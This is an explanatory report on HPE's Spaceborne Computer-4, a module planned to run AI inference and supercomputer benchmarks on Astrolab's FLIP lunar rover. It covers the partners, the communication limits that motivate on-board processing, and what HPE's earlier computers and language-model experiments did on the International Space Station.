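# HPE's Spaceborne Computer-4: running AI and supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon

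## What HPE announced, and who does what

Spaceborne Computer-4 (SBC-4) is a small computer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American maker of servers and data-centre equipment, has built to run on the surface of the Moon. It is the fourth in a line that began in August 2017, when HPE sent the first Spaceborne Computer to the International Space Station, and the first meant to leave Earth orbit. HPE issued a press release about it on October 20, 2026, titled "HPE Spaceborne Computer to power high performance computing and AI on the Moon". SBC-4 will ride on FLIP (the FLEX Lunar Innovation Platform), an uncrewed rover of about 480 kg from the Californian company Astrolab. A robotic lander called Griffin-1 will set the rover down near the lunar south pole, on a flight HPE expects in late 2026. There the computer will run AI models and some standard supercomputer speed tests during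 a rover mission that should last about a year.

HPE had first announced a Moon computer two years earlier, on June 18, 2024, according to its timeline of the program, *Accelerating space exploration with the Spaceborne Computer*. It originally planned to put the computer on Astrolab's FLEX rover. FLIP is a smaller version of FLEX, according to Leong (2026), *NASA And HPE Are Launching An AI Supercomputer Straight To The Moon*.

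Almost everything public about the plan comes from HPE and its partners. News outlets relied mainly on the press release, a press briefing before it, or interviews with HPE staff, so when several outlets agree on a detail, they usually got it from the same source.

### The terms

HPE describes the project as edge computing, which means processing data at or near where instruments collect it instead of first sending it to a distant data centre. HPE recommends this approach for sites with little or no connectivity in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise accelerates space exploration* (2021), written for an earlier computer in the series. On Earth, such a site might be a ship or a remote mine. A rover on the Moon is in a similar position, but its link to Earth is much longer and has less bandwidth.

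High-performance computing (HPC) is the kind of heavy numerical calculation that weather forecasters and physicists do on supercomputers. A benchmark is a fixed task that people run on different computers to compare their speed. SBC-4 will do HPC only in the limited sense that it will run benchmark programs that supercomputer centres also use. It is not a supercomputer, though Leong and other reporters call it one. A modern supercomputer has thousands of processors and fills a hall, while SBC-4 is about the size of a thick tablet. On its program page, HPE more accurately calls it "an advanced compute module" and claims only the first HPC benchmarks on the lunar surface.

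The AI part of the plan relies on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions. Some can also interpret images. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good, which for a large model takes a data centre weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model on new input. It needs far less computing, and a small enough model can run on modest chips. SBC-4 has a low-power CPU (a general-purpose processor) and a low-power GPU (a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits AI), so its work with language models and images will be inference.

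Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts are ordinary components that were not designed to resist radiation. Spacecraft builders have traditionally preferred radiation-hardened chips, which cost much more and are usually years behind in speed. HPE has used ordinary parts from the start. In a press release about its station computers, HPE (2024) described them as "built from commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) servers". Mark Fernandez, HPE's chief scientist for space technology, says that standard mass-produced components also make up most of the new module, according to ServerNews' *На Луне вот-вот появится почти обычный суперкомпьютер на колёсах* (2026), a Russian trade site's report. HPE also advertises SBC-4 as a module built for space, which can be true as well because the module as a whole is a new design, even though most of its parts are not.

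### The planned tests

Tom's Hardware's *HPE says it will run the first supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon* and ITPro's report, *HPE is taking AI to the moon* (2026), between them list these tests:

- **Supercomputer benchmarks.** The computer will run High Performance LINPACK (HPL) and High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), two standard programs that time how fast a machine solves large systems of equations.
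- **Language models.** LLMs will look up stored documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and will also help to analyse images and monitor the surroundings.
- **Vision inference.** Already trained AI models will interpret pictures on the spot.
- **Lidar processing.** The computer will work through data from a lidar, an instrument that measures distances with laser pulses, for mapping, navigation and terrain analysis.
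- **An AI services container.** A container is a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run, and HPE wants to show that it can deploy AI applications on the Moon in this form.
- **NASA's FLUID.** The name stands for Federated Learning for Unbounded and Intelligent Decentralization, and the experiment will try to coordinate three AI models, with data from the Earth, the Moon and the space station.
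- **NASA's document search.** A specially tuned LLM will find and interpret documents stored on board.
- **Deloitte's Silent Shield.** This security software will watch for signs of a cyberattack.

Most of these are demonstrations that mainly show whether the software runs and keeps running. HPL and HPCG, however, produce scores that HPE can compare with the same module's scores on Earth.

### Who does what

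HPE supplies the computer that will travel on Astrolab's rover, with flash storage from the Japanese firm Kioxia and processors from a partner that has asked HPE not to name it. HPE also supplies products that stay on Earth, including software that links the lunar module with ground systems and sends results back securely. Astrolab's mission control centre in Hawthorne, California, will use equipment from HPE and run HPE Private Cloud, a pool of computing and storage that serves a single organisation. ITPro reports that this system is for storage, while Fišer's *HPE pošle výkonný počítač na Měsíc. Bude tam provozovat umělou inteligenci*, a close Czech retelling of the release, says it is for analysis in near real time. The same system could easily do both. HPE CloudOps Software will manage and automate the workloads. Some of the mission's computing will therefore stay in California however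 well the lunar module performs.

Astrolab builds FLIP, the rover that will carry SBC-4, and will operate it from Hawthorne. FLIP will carry 20 scientific payloads, including a lidar mapper and a sensor for detecting helium-3, a rare isotope, in the lunar soil, according to *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* (2026), a news item that relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The AI models are to work on data from the rover's lidar and cameras, so a fault in one of those instruments could spoil a test even if the computer works properly.

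Astrolab has its own reasons for taking part. ServerNews describes FLIP as mainly a proving ground for technology that could go into later vehicles. In a statement published in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (*На Місяці буде працювати суперкомп'ютер HPE Spaceborne Computer-4*), Astrolab's founder and chief executive, Jaret Matthews, said the flight was a chance to show that commercial rovers can support research and technology development. *HPE is taking AI to the moon* reports that at the press briefing he predicted data would be the Moon's "most valuable export" for a long time to come. A company that hopes to sell data would clearly benefit from a computer that can sort and shrink it before transmission.

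Astrobotic developed the Griffin-1 lander and is now a division of Voyager Technologies, according to ServerNews. Tom's Hardware and Fišer therefore credit the lander to Voyager, while the space journalist Jeff Foust calls it Astrobotic's. Griffin-1 is meant to deliver the FLIP rover intact to the region of Mons Mouton, a mountain near the Moon's south pole, where the rover will then drive.

SpaceX is providing the rocket, a Falcon Heavy, which Astrobotic chose for Griffin-1 in 2021, years before HPE's computer had any connection with the flight. News coverage of SBC-4 contains little about the rocket. Fišer's account names the lander but not the rocket, and the hardware site ServeTheHome assumes a SpaceX launch. Fierce Network's *HPE, Astrolab will take edge computing to the moon in 2026* mentions SpaceX, but it describes an older plan for SpaceX to launch the larger FLEX rover, so it isn't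 evidence for the present flight.

NASA has three roles. It is a buyer through Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), a program in which it pays private companies to deliver cargo to the Moon instead of building and flying its own landers. The company that wins a delivery builds the lander and arranges the launch, so SpaceX works for Astrobotic, not for NASA or HPE. NASA also owns cargo on FLIP, which Foust reports is carrying payloads from four NASA centres. Its third role is as a user of SBC-4, with FLUID and the document search. HPE built the computer and NASA has booked time on it, so Leong's headline, which has the two launching it together, is misleading about their roles.

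Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm, has the narrowest role. It contributes its own software, Silent Shield, which looks for unusual behaviour in the system and tries to predict attacks. The flight therefore also demonstrates a Deloitte product, much as it does for HPE and Astrolab.

### The Moon Base program

HPE describes the flight as a mission for NASA's Moon Base program, which aims to establish a lasting outpost near the lunar south pole, with robotic landers delivering equipment and experiments before crews arrive. The program complements Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA pays for the delivery through CLPS as part of the larger Moon Base effort. ITPro calls the program "Moon Base II" rather than "Moon Base"; the numeral may be the mission number.

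The rover fits more obviously into this scheme. Earlier in 2026, NASA selected Astrolab to provide rovers for Artemis astronauts. *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* cites MIT Technology Review as describing FLIP as the first in a series of vehicles that NASA has contracted from Astrolab. The company could use what it learns about wheels, batteries and dust on this trip in the vehicles that astronauts will later drive.

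The computer is less closely connected to the program. HPE says that SBC-4 will test whether advanced computing is suitable for future missions and for an "emerging lunar economy", meaning paid work on and around the Moon. It is therefore an experiment, and HPE does not present it as part of the base or as a machine that astronauts will rely on.

### What has already happened

In a program page entry dated February 12, 2026, eight months before the press release, HPE reported that it had delivered SBC-4 to Astrolab and that the module was "mechanically integrated" into FLIP. This means technicians had fastened the computer to the rover. Engineers normally also have to connect power and data lines, test the computer together with the rover's other systems, and attach the loaded rover to its lander, but the entry does not cover those steps.

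HPE displayed the module at HPE Discover 2026, its customer conference, where ServeTheHome photographed it on the back of an Astrolab rover. Companies often bring replicas to such shows, so the photos are better evidence of what SBC-4 looks like than of how complete the flight hardware was.

The rest is still planned, although one line on HPE's program page describes the Spaceborne series as "now, powering AI on the Moon". Elsewhere on the page, HPE writes more accurately that SBC-4 "plans to power" AI there, and the February entry describes preparation for a future launch. Before SBC-4 can run its first program on the Moon, the rocket has to launch, Griffin-1 has to land, and FLIP has to survive the trip with its power supply and radio link working, none of which HPE controls.

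## Why process data on the Moon instead of on Earth

*HPE is taking AI to the moon* reports that Astrolab's Jaret Matthews gave two reasons at the press briefing for processing data on the Moon: signals take time to travel to and from Earth, and the link can carry only a limited amount of data. Judging by the numbers, the data limit is a much stronger reason than the delay. Waiting a few seconds for a lunar rover to respond is a nuisance for an operator on Earth, but sending home everything that a camera and a lidar record could take many times longer than recording it.

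### Delay

The Moon is on average 384,400 km away, and radio waves travel at about 299,800 km per second, so a signal takes 384,400 / 299,800 ≈ 1.28 seconds to get there. When an operator on Earth spots a rock in a picture from the rover, the picture is already about 1.3 seconds old, and the command to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to reach the rover. The total delay is about 2.6 seconds, plus the operator's reaction time.

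Real links are slower because ground stations, networks and software add delay. For VIPER, a NASA rover designed for the same mountain as FLIP, engineers planned on a signal round trip of about 6 to 10 seconds.

The distance a rover covers in that time depends on its speed. ERNEST, a prototype rover from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), drove about 26 km across a Californian desert (NASA, 2026). *Meet ERNEST, NASA's Next-Generation Rover Designed to Be Faster and Tougher* (Rabie, 2026) reports that the drive took 37 hours, which gives an average speed of 0.7 km per hour. The table compares ERNEST with the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1, which drove at 0.1 km per hour in 1970, and with a vehicle travelling at 10 km per hour, roughly the speed of the Apollo astronauts' car.

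| Speed | Light delay only (2.6 s) | Slow lunar link (10 s) | Mars at its farthest (44 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m per hour | 7 cm | 28 cm | 73 m |
| 0.7 km per hour | 0.5 m | 1.9 m | 510 m |
| 10 km per hour | 7 m | 28 m | 7.3 km |

A robotic rover travels a couple of metres at most during the lunar delay. That is enough to put a wheel over the edge of a crater, but an operator can avoid this by driving a short distance, stopping, and waiting for a new picture. ERNEST would take about 10 seconds to drive 2 metres on the Moon. If it waited 10 seconds after every 2 metres, its average speed would halve.

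Matthews wants a platform that can drive hundreds of kilometres and run semi-autonomously for long periods when no astronauts are present, according to 凤凰网's *人类首次！超级计算机将登陆月球，还要跑AI实验* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the halved speed, driving 300 km non-stop would take about 36 days instead of 18. That is tolerable in a year-long mission, but someone would have to control the platform throughout.

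The same method would be too slow on Mars, where a rover waiting 44 minutes between steps would manage about 33 steps, or 65 metres, a day. The 44-minute figure is a round-trip delay given by HPE's Mark Fernandez, as reported by VnExpress' *Robot AI đầu tiên sắp bay tới Mặt Trăng* (2026). In *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon*, Fernandez puts the delay at up to 20 minutes. The two figures are compatible if the shorter one is one-way, since Mars at its farthest is about 400 million km away, or 22 minutes by radio.

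ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4 Bringing AI Compute* describes the module as a way for "distant missions" to make decisions on the spot when the communication delay is too long. That argument is strong for Mars but weak for FLIP, particularly because much of SBC-4's own work won't involve quick decisions. Norm Follett, who directs technical marketing for HPE's space products, said on the company's podcast *Technology Now* that many of the experiments will run as batches. The computer will work through a job on its own, save the results, and send them during its next communication slot.

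### Bandwidth

Those slots are the more serious constraint. SBC-4 has no radio of its own and depends on FLIP's, and Follett expects very limited bandwidth, available only for short periods. He also expects communication to be the largest expense of lunar work after the rockets. He roughly estimates that moving data by satellite costs ten times as much as moving it on the ground, and that moving it between the Earth and the Moon costs a hundred times as much. He admits that estimates vary, and HPE has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells computers for processing data on site.

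Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost Mission 1 landed on the Moon in March 2025 and worked on the surface for about two weeks. It sent nearly 120 gigabytes of raw data to Earth, according to NVIDIA, whose chips Firefly will use to process images in lunar orbit on its next mission. If all the data came down in those two weeks, the average rate was 120 gigabytes × 8 bits / 1.2 million seconds, or about 0.8 megabits per second. The peak rate must have been higher, since a lander doesn't transmit all the time. A rover that shares its link among 20 payloads may have much less for each.

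The next table shows how long various files would take to send at 0.8 megabits per second. The examples use an ordinary 12-megapixel camera that records 12 bits per pixel and a lidar that records 300,000 points a second at 16 bytes each. The lidar's rate is that of a common model for self-driving cars. These figures are illustrative, not the specifications of FLIP's instruments.

| What the rover sends | Size | Time to send |
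|---|---|---|
| One raw photograph | 18 MB | 3 minutes |
| The same photograph, compressed | 2 MB | 20 seconds |
| One minute of raw lidar data | 288 MB | 48 minutes |
| A list of hazards found in the data | 10 kB | 0.1 seconds |
| Everything on a full 1 TB drive, the size of SBC-4's | 1 TB | 116 days |

The radio link can handle photographs, especially after compression, which spacecraft have used for decades and which needs no AI. But the lidar in this example produces data 48 times faster than the radio can send it, so its operators have to run it only briefly, discard most of its output, or process the output on the rover.

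Follett gives the example of a program that compares successive photographs and reports only what has changed. Such a report leaves out anything the programmers did not think to look for. Scientists are still studying Blue Ghost's raw images, according to NVIDIA, and they could not do that with only a list of hazards. As a compromise, a rover with a large drive can keep the raw data, send a summary, and transmit the few pieces that people on Earth request. If the rover fails, they lose any raw data they have not yet requested.

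Near the south pole, the link can also disappear altogether. According to an Aerospace America article on VIPER, the Earth sinks below the local horizon for about two weeks as the Moon moves around its orbit. Without a relay satellite, radio contact stops until the Earth rises again. A two-week gap matters far more than a 2.6-second delay, and a computer on the rover could in principle work through it. A Robohub chart illustrates the gain by comparing a robot team that stops at every blackout with one that keeps assigning itself work. The gain depends on the machine having power and on people trusting it to act unsupervised. VIPER's planners expected their rover to hibernate for half of its 100-day season.

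### The 30,000-fold reduction

In its 2024 press release about Spaceborne Computer-2, HPE claimed that processing data aboard the International Space Station made possible a 30,000-fold reduction in download size. A footnote describes the case behind this figure, a 2.8-gigabyte set of life-science data that took about 18 hours to reach Earth in the traditional way in March 2022. Spaceborne Computer-2 processed the data on board and produced a 92-kilobyte file, which took about two seconds to send.

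The ratio is calculated correctly (2.8 gigabytes / 92 kilobytes ≈ 30,400), but it comes from a single case and depends almost entirely on what people want to know. In the table above, reducing the minute of lidar data to the list of hazards gives a similar factor, about 29,000. Reducing the compressed photograph to the same list gives a factor of only 200, and a researcher who needs the whole photograph gets no reduction.

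The times are harder to compare than the sizes. HPE's figure of two seconds covers only the transmission, not the minutes or hours the computer spent on the analysis. Sending 2.8 gigabytes in 18 hours is about 0.35 megabits per second, whereas the station's main link has been able to carry 600 megabits per second since 2019. At that full rate, the raw data would have come down in under 40 seconds. The experiment evidently had a small share of the link, or its data spent most of the 18 hours in a queue. The delay matters to researchers, but a higher priority or a larger share of the link would also have reduced it.

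A rate of 0.35 megabits per second is close to Blue Ghost's average. But a rover on the Moon can't switch to a 600-megabit-per-second link when its data becomes urgent, so HPE's example is more relevant to the Moon than to the space station where it happened.

### The case for leaving the computer at home

HPE used to say that lunar missions could manage without computers like this one. In a text about the first Spaceborne Computer, which Digitalisation World carried, HPE presented the machine as preparation for Mars and said that processing data on Earth "works for space exploration on the moon". Later publicity that Tech Observer reproduced called the same approach "feasible" for lunar research, because communication there is close to real time. HPE was right about the delay, and that argument still holds because the distance hasn't changed, though instruments now produce more data.

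The Soviet Union had shown by 1970 that people on Earth could drive a rover on the Moon. A crew of five near Simferopol, in Crimea, drove Lunokhod 1 with a delay of about 2.5 seconds, according to Space Daily's *In November 1970, a Soviet rover the size of a bathtub rolled* (2026). Lunokhod 1 was the first vehicle to drive on another world and covered more than 10 km in about ten months. Its successor, Lunokhod 2, covered about 39 km in 1973. NASA also planned to drive VIPER interactively from Earth, and its engineers left part of the rover's software on the ground, where computing is cheap and they can repair it.

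Fernandez argues that the signal delay is a problem even on the Moon. The delay is shorter than on Mars, he says, but operators still see outdated data, and the Soviets lost two Lunokhod rovers to operator errors that the delay caused. His remark appears in VnExpress' report, which took it from MIT Technology Review.

The usual histories of the two lunar rovers don't support Fernandez's claim. Lunokhod 1 lasted more than three times its planned three months and fell silent in September 1971, apparently because the radioactive source that kept it warm at night had run down. Only Lunokhod 2 was lost to a driving accident. In May 1973 its crew drove it into a crater, where its open lid, which held the solar panel, scooped up soil from the wall. When the crew closed the lid, soil fell onto the radiator that cooled the rover, and it overheated. That was an operator error, and old pictures may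 have contributed to it, but the crew's main difficulty seems to have been that they couldn't see the wall behind the rover. So one of the two losses fits half of the claim. The Soviet Union also sent two small rovers to Mars in 1971, but nobody ever drove them, because one crashed with its lander and the other's lander stopped transmitting almost at once.

Even a rover that must steer itself may not need a powerful computer. NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance have driven semi-autonomously on Mars for years with processors that VnExpress compares to late-1990s laptops. China's Chang'e 6 mission, which landed on the far side of the Moon in 2024, used a rover with simple neural networks for navigation. These rovers show that basic autonomy is possible without a GPU, though a GPU would allow larger models and faster processing.

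### Mars and crowded links

One reply is that the Moon is a place to test computers for Mars. Follett calls it a stepping stone to Mars, where a rover or a crew can't wait for help from Earth. It is much better to discover a fault in a new computer three days from home than seven months away. Matthews says SBC-4 will run a JPL program for finding a rover's position, though JPL used that program on Mars first. The argument for testing on the Moon is reasonable for the hardware but weaker for the communication delay, since engineers can imitate a 44-minute wait in any laboratory by holding back messages.

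Controlling rovers remotely also takes many people. The Lunokhod 1 rover needed five operators, and at that rate a base with ten rovers would need fifty on every shift. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes a NASA plan to avoid this by sending three small rovers that would receive a single instruction and plan together how to explore an area.

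Ten rovers would also have to share the radio link. If they divided Blue Ghost's average rate equally, each raw photograph in the table would take half an hour to send instead of three minutes, while the list of hazards would still take only a second. More antennas on Earth would help, and the lander company Intuitive Machines began assembling its own network of large dishes in 2019 because it feared that NASA's Deep Space Network, which serves missions across the solar system, was over capacity. But extra dishes alone are unlikely to be enough, because ten lidars of the kind in the table would together produce 384 megabits per second, nearly 500 times Blue Ghost's average.

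## What HPE's earlier computers did on the space station

HPE's main evidence that ordinary computer parts can work on the Moon comes from the International Space Station, where it first installed a computer built from them in 2017. That computer lost nearly half its drives and lost power several times, yet it reportedly never produced a wrong answer. The most detailed accounts come from the ISS National Laboratory, which gives companies and universities access to the station. The laboratory sponsored the mission, and its articles rely partly on interviews with HPE's engineers.

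### Spaceborne Computer-1

Rupak Biswas of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed putting a current processor in space, observing how radiation affected it, and correcting the resulting errors with software, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. NASA approached Silicon Graphics International, which had built supercomputers for Ames and which HPE soon bought. Mark Fernandez, who developed the protective software, told the magazine that no one had publicly predicted that the computer would last more than four days.

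HPE took 13 months to go from first design to launch, according to HPE's history of the program (2024). It used two servers of a model it already sold, each with two Intel Xeon processors. CPU Shack's *Intel Broadwell Broadens its Horizons…In Space* (2017), a post on a hobbyist site, gives the mass as 116 pounds (53 kg) and says the only modification was replacing air cooling with liquid cooling. Eng Lim Goh, who led the project, described two problems in The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals* (2019). The servers were too deep for the station's racks, so HPE turned them sideways and used two slots. They also needed alternating current, but the station's solar panels supply direct current, so NASA provided converters. The computer passed at least 146 safety tests and certifications before launch, eWeek reported.

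HPE kept two identical servers on Earth and ran the same programs on them and on the pair in orbit, to compare the answers and running times. Smith reported in *On the Edge of the Edge* (2021) that the pair in orbit reached 1.1 teraflops, or 1.1 trillion calculations per second, on the High Performance LINPACK benchmark. Popular Science compared a teraflop to the speed of a late-1990s supercomputer. By 2017 that speed was ordinary for two good servers, but the result mattered because they sustained it in orbit. Goh called the decline in performance "minimal", while his colleague Norm Follett says there was none.

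Accounts differ on how long the computer ran because they measure different periods. A caption in Smith's article gives 657 days of round-the-clock operation, Smith's earlier *Supercomputing in Space* (2019) gives 615 days aboard the station, and Goh says 1.6 years. The computer left Earth on August 14, 2017, started up in mid-September, shut down for good on April 22, 2019, and splashed down on June 3. It was about 657 days from launch to splashdown, about 615 from launch to final shutdown, and about 585, or 1.6 years, from first startup to final shutdown. Only the last figure measures operation, which went well beyond the planned year.

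In that time the computer completed 53,936 runs, all successfully, according to the conference slides of Fernandez (2023), *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing*. It also crossed the South Atlantic Anomaly 6,879 times. In this region, the inner of Earth's two radiation belts dips closest to the surface and often disturbs electronics in orbit. Most of the runs were benchmarks, but a team from NASA's Langley Research Center also ran Mars landing code more than 2,000 times without a bit error.

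If the 53,936 runs were independent, the true failure rate was very probably below 3 / 53,936, or about one in 18,000. This is strong evidence that ordinary servers can calculate correctly in orbit, but it comes from only one pair of servers and runs of that length.

### What went wrong

The solid-state drives were the weakest part. Nine of the 20 failed, but the computer kept duplicate copies of all its data and lost none. In an ordinary data centre, roughly 1% of such drives fail each year, so the expected number of failures among 20 would have been less than one. Smith and The Register give no failure figure for the drives in the twins on Earth. That figure would have helped to show whether space or a bad batch caused the failures.

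In 2019 Goh suspected that the drives' controller chips had caused the failures, because some drives recovered when the computer restarted. In *The unusual art of data storage in space*, an episode of the *Technology Now* podcast, Tyler Nelson of Kioxia, HPE's storage supplier, later blamed a supercapacitor, a component that stores a small reserve of electricity. Kioxia no longer uses that type. If Nelson is right, the problem was a poor component that a manufacturer can replace, and the failures are weaker evidence of how radiation affects flash memory.

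One of the four power supplies also failed, but each server had a spare, so the failure didn't interrupt any work. The whole computer restarted four times. Smith mentions a tripped circuit breaker and an astronaut whose knee hit the emergency power switch, and HPE's timeline also lists a shutdown after a false fire alarm. After the astronaut hit the switch, the computer resumed where it had stopped, without losing data.

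In *The new frontier is supercomputing in space*, another episode of the podcast, Follett nevertheless says that the computer "never went down" in a year and a half. This is true only if one ignores interruptions caused by the station or its crew. The restarts are better evidence for the lunar plan than an unbroken run would have been, since a rover is likely to cut its computer's power at some point.

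The servers in orbit also had more correctable memory errors than their twins. Server memory stores extra check bits that let it detect and repair a single flipped bit. When errors accumulated in one block of memory, HPE's software stopped using that block before the errors became too numerous to repair.

HPE ran one of the station's servers as fast as possible and the other as slowly as possible, expecting the slow one to have fewer errors. Both had about the same number. HPE welcomed this because it meant fast computing carried no penalty. But HPE's protective software was designed to slow the computer when conditions worsened, and the result suggests that slowing down does little to prevent flipped bits, though it can still reduce heat and power consumption.

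Weightlessness caused a fault nobody had anticipated. Loose wires floated into the cooling fans, which gradually wore them down and filled the case with dust. HPE tied down the wires in the next computer. This fault shouldn't recur on the Moon, because the Moon has gravity and SBC-4 has no fans.

### Spaceborne Computer-2

The second computer launched on February 20, 2021, and astronauts installed it at the end of April. HPE planned to keep it on the station for two to three years, according to I-Connect007's *HPE Accelerates Space Exploration with In-Space Commercial Edge Computing, AI Capabilities*. It had twice the processing power of the first and, more importantly for AI, GPUs. Each of its two lockers held a rugged Edgeline server with a GPU and a more conventional ProLiant server. HPE moved the power converter inside the case and made the lockers easier for astronauts to open.

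By April 2022 the computer had completed 24 experiments, ITPro reported in *HPE's supercomputer helps ISS astronauts experiment in space*. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested neural networks that estimate flood extent and damage to buildings from radar images. Cornell University simulated the 3D printing of metal parts, and the Finnish company Cumucore tested software for a 5G network. The total also includes programs by students in India, including one that calculates the fuel needed for a given journey. The experiments covered many kinds of software, but we can tell little from the total about how demanding they were. Fernandez told SpaceNews in 2024 that HPE could only carry out "proof of concepts" on the computer, and could not charge for it or put anything into production on it.

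The best-known experiment checked spacewalkers' gloves for damage. Gripping tools and handrails wears the gloves out, and a cut could let air escape. After a spacewalk, astronauts take hundreds of photographs of the gloves and send them to Earth, where NASA staff look for damage. NASA, HPE and Microsoft built an AI model that ran on the station, marked possible damage in the photographs and sent the marked pictures to NASA's engineers.

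The model ran in less than 45 seconds. HPE's partners often compare this with five days for the old method, which Fernandez's slides describe as the time a group of people needed to analyse the pictures and make a recommendation. KIOXIA's *How SSDs Enable Experiments in Space on the ISS* (2025) instead presents both figures as data transfer times. The slides put the download itself at "about a day" for 899 megabytes. In *How a supercomputer on the International Space Station is revolutionising science*, also a *Technology Now* episode, Fernandez gives the speed of the computer's link to Earth as 2 megabits per second. At that speed the download would take one hour, so the pictures evidently spent most of the day waiting to be sent.

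None of these accounts reports how often the model missed a damaged glove or flagged an undamaged one. For safety equipment, those error rates matter more than speed. Follett says NASA still does the old inspection alongside the new one while it tests the system. The experiment showed that an image-recognition model could run on the station and produce results quickly, but NASA had not yet decided to rely on those results.

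In October 2021 HPE also simulated a failure. It used Serviceguard, a program that moves work from a failed server to a healthy one, and the system recovered in less than 30 seconds. Most real failures are harder to handle, because the backup may be faulty too and the failing server may have corrupted data before anyone noticed. The method requires a second server. Nelson described an early plan to put two computers on a lunar rover, but HPE's announcement describes a single module on FLIP.

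A strong solar storm in May 2024, which produced auroras far from the poles, was a less artificial test. Nelson says it flipped four bits in a processor's cache (the small, fast memory inside the chip) and none in the drives.

HPE brought one of the computer's two lockers back to Earth in 2023, updated its software and security, and added four drives of about 30 terabytes each. The locker launched back to the station on January 30, 2024. KIOXIA, which lists 16 drives in the computer, said in October 2025 that none had had any problems. At the first computer's failure rate, about seven would have failed by then. KIOXIA is describing its own product, but a difference that large supports Nelson's view that the earlier drives had a bad component.

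### The numbering

No separate machine called Spaceborne Computer-3 has flown. HPE originally called the first computer the Spaceborne Computer and added the "1" retroactively. The refurbished locker went up in 2024 and rejoined the half that had stayed in orbit, so ISS National Lab (2024) kept the name Spaceborne Computer-2, although it called the flight the "third launch" of the Spaceborne Computer. Engineers informally called it "Spaceborne-2.5".

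At that time HPE was saving the number 3 for the Moon. Fernandez expected names of the form "Spaceborne 3-X", with X as the destination, and SpaceNews reported that Spaceborne Computer-3 would go to the Moon later in the decade. HPE later counted the 2024 locker as the third computer, which made the lunar module the fourth.

| Launch | HPE's name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Spaceborne Computer, later Spaceborne Computer-1 | |
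| February 2021 | Spaceborne Computer-2 | |
| January 2024 | Spaceborne Computer-2, one refurbished locker | Spaceborne-2.5, Spaceborne Computer-3 |
| Planned, to the Moon | Spaceborne Computer-4 | Spaceborne Computer-3 (in 2024), Spaceborne Lunar |

"Spaceborne Computer-3" may therefore mean the lunar project in a 2024 article and the refurbished locker in a later one. Follett has also mentioned plans to send a Spaceborne 5 to the space station.

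### Language models on the station

On August 1, 2024, the American contractor Booz Allen (2024) announced that it had run what it believed to be the first large language model in space on Spaceborne Computer-2. The model was meant to help astronauts find information in instruction manuals and other documents. According to Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space*, the program used retrieval-augmented generation, which HPE also plans to use on the Moon, and found the relevant passages with an inverted index, which lists where each word occurs. Many such systems instead use a vector database, which represents passages as long lists of numbers and searches for similar meanings, but Booz Allen thought that would use too much power for the station.

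The company built the system in eight weeks, sent it up as a container and ran it four times with new questions during one communication window. It reported "repeatable responses", which shows that the software behaved consistently but not that its answers were correct. It did not state the model's size. In a later article, Booz Allen contrasts its next system with "simply locating and displaying specific sentences verbatim", so the first one may have worked more like a search engine than a chatbot.

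The next system was Space Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that Booz Allen and Meta trained further on questions about space. It could interpret both images and text, and was meant to help astronauts with repairs and faults by summarising technical documents and listing the sources. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* that it was "fully functional" in a test on April 24, 2025.

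SiliconANGLE's *Meta, Booz Allen develop 'Space Llama' AI system* (2025) reports that the Llama 3.2 models range from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Neither Booz Allen's article nor Meta's announcement specifies which one flew. Only two versions of Llama 3.2 handle images, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the smaller needs 22 gigabytes of memory and the larger 180. Fernandez's slides list 64 gigabytes for the station's GPU server, so the 11-billion version is much more likely. Strong compression could make the larger one fit, but it would probably run slowly on a low-power GPU. The companies didn't identify the NVIDIA GPU either, according to *Booz Allen Hamilton, Meta Send an LLM to the Stars*.

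In an announcement reproduced in Pipeline's *Meta Llama Heads Into Orbit*, Meta said that the team had cut the time for AI tasks "from minutes to just over a second". Meta did not say which tasks these were, or how long the questions and answers were. Booz Allen claimed that the additional training made the model 30% more trustworthy and eliminated all false responses, and it guaranteed that Space Llama would never hallucinate (invent facts). It did not say how many test questions it used or how it measured trustworthiness. Looking up documents and refusing unrelated questions reduce errors, but a model can still misread the right page, and no finite test can guarantee that it will never invent facts.

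Booz Allen rated Space Llama at level 8 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. Level 8 means that a finished system has passed its tests, while level 9 requires successful use in a real mission.

In a smaller project, the company Satlyt has put a language model on a satellite to analyse system logs and software errors, according to Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*. The model, Gemma 3, has 1 billion parameters, stored in compressed form. A satellite has no crew or cabin air, so this project is in some ways closer than Space Llama to what HPE plans on the Moon, and is better evidence that a language model can run on an uncrewed spacecraft. However, Gemma 3 is probably much smaller than the model used in Space Llama.

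### From the station to the rover

Fernandez told SpaceNews that he had been "babied and coddled" with the computers on the station, and that the Moon would be a different world. The biggest difference is probably cooling. Spaceborne Computer-2 used both cabin air and one of the station's water loops, and Fernandez called the results outstanding. FLIP has neither, so SBC-4 has to pass its heat through its case to the rover. The years on the station provide almost no evidence that this will work. At night, the computer has to be kept warm instead.

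The experience with power is more relevant. Fernandez found the station's electricity "not that clean and not that reliable", but the first computer restarted successfully after every interruption. FLIP's supply will be less dependable, though the software will have to save and resume work in much the same way. On the Moon, the computer may also have to restart after a long, cold shutdown, which never happened on the station.

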